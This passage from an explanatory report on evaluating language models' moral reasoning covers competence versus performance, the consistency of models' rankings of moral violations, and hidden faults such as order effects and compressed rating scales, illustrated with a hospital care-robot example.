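A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, grades answers against a stated moral theory. Models told to reason under each theory averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% for a contractarian theory based on mutual advantage. Each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own criteria, so some of the difference may come from harder dilemmas or criteria.

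### Performance and competence

A model could satisfy every criterion by imitating good moral writing. Julia Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms follow the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on particular occasions.

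Competence matters in practice because good performance on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further difficulties from the roadmap: many considerations interact in a moral case, some of them irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks.

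Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). The tests use new cases that a model can't have memorised, and vary one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so that detail should change the model's verdict. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. For the care robot, a competent model should favour calling the nurse more strongly if the medicine is vital, but its answer should not change if the ward is on a different floor.

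A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the strongest models agreed closely with human majority labels but gave systematically different reasons. The paper compared stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts. Varying the facts of a case is a better test because it shows which changes affect the model's answer.

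### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

Weighing moral values seems to require at least a consistent ranking of which violations are worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for such a ranking in five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had to choose the morally worse of two briefly described acts, each of which violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

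Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers repeated these with six sets of acts, from more to less severe, and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly instead of sampling. Each set then had to pass three tests:

- **Weak:** some ranking exists such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked violation at least half the time.
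- **High-certainty:** the same, but at least 90% of the time.
- **Mixture:** the choices could come from drawing at random among several rankings, as in a group of people who each have a consistent order.

| Test | All models (of 60 sets) | GPT-5.2 (of 12 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 36 | 10 |
| High-certainty | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture | 13 | 5 |

The 60% pass rate on the weak test is far above chance, so the models' choices clearly have some structure. If the direction of each preference were random, the preferences would form a ranking only about one time in 416 (5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns).

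The structure is unstable, though. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care went from the worst violation to the second least bad. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that picked whichever act came first could even pass the weak test. Its ranking would then reverse when the order was swapped.

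Failing the test is not always a moral fault. The models had to choose between violations that may be incomparable, and forced answers can fail to form a consistent ranking when the model had no reason to rank every pair. Wasson and colleagues tested only models without reasoning, because they needed the probability of the first token, and they leave open whether reasoning first would help. Passing is necessary for this kind of competence but doesn't establish it, since a process with no moral content can also produce a ranking.

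When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three of the robot's options shows how averaging can produce such a ranking. Its numbers are the probabilities that a model prefers one option to another.

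| | B over C | C over D | B over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second wording | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With the first wording, the model prefers B to C, C to D and D to B, and with the second it reverses all three preferences. Averaging the two results gives the ranking B, C, D, which the model produces under neither wording.

This complicates the earlier advice to average over response forms. Averaging removes a bias towards the first option or the word "no", but the designer should first check each form for cycles.

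### Faults that one accuracy figure hides

Suppose people rate four acts 0, 3, 7 and 10 out of 10 for acceptability, and a model rates them 4, 4.6, 5.4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, and with a cut-off of 5 the accuracy is 100%. But if the care robot vetoes only options that the model scores below 2, it will never veto anything, even an act that people rate 0. Comparing the model's lowest and highest scores with people's would show that the model doesn't use the ends of the scale.

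A similar fault, which affects particular cases, is that models cautiously avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which concerns clinical scoring, notes that language models used as raters tend to avoid the extreme scores that matter most for screening decisions. In moral cases, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that models often start out more cautious than people where people nearly all agree. A test should therefore include a few cases with obvious answers, such as a patient who has stopped breathing, and check that the score reaches the end of the scale. The opposite fault also occurs, as Grizzard's exaggerated ratings show, so a designer needs to measure caution before correcting for it.

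A test that presents each pair of options only once can't detect whether a model's ranking depends on the order in which the options appear. A model that reverses its ranking on half the pairs when the options are swapped could have the same accuracy score as a model that never does. The designer should report how many rankings stay the same after the swap as well as how many are correct.

Averages can also hide disagreement, because very different sets of ratings can have the same mean. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) warns that a model's ratings can match the human average but vary far too little. Comparing the spread of the ratings would show this, if the test includes enough cases on which people disagree. On a test where 90% of the cases are clear, a model can get all the others wrong and still score 90%, so the hospital should report separate results for the cases on which its staff disagree.
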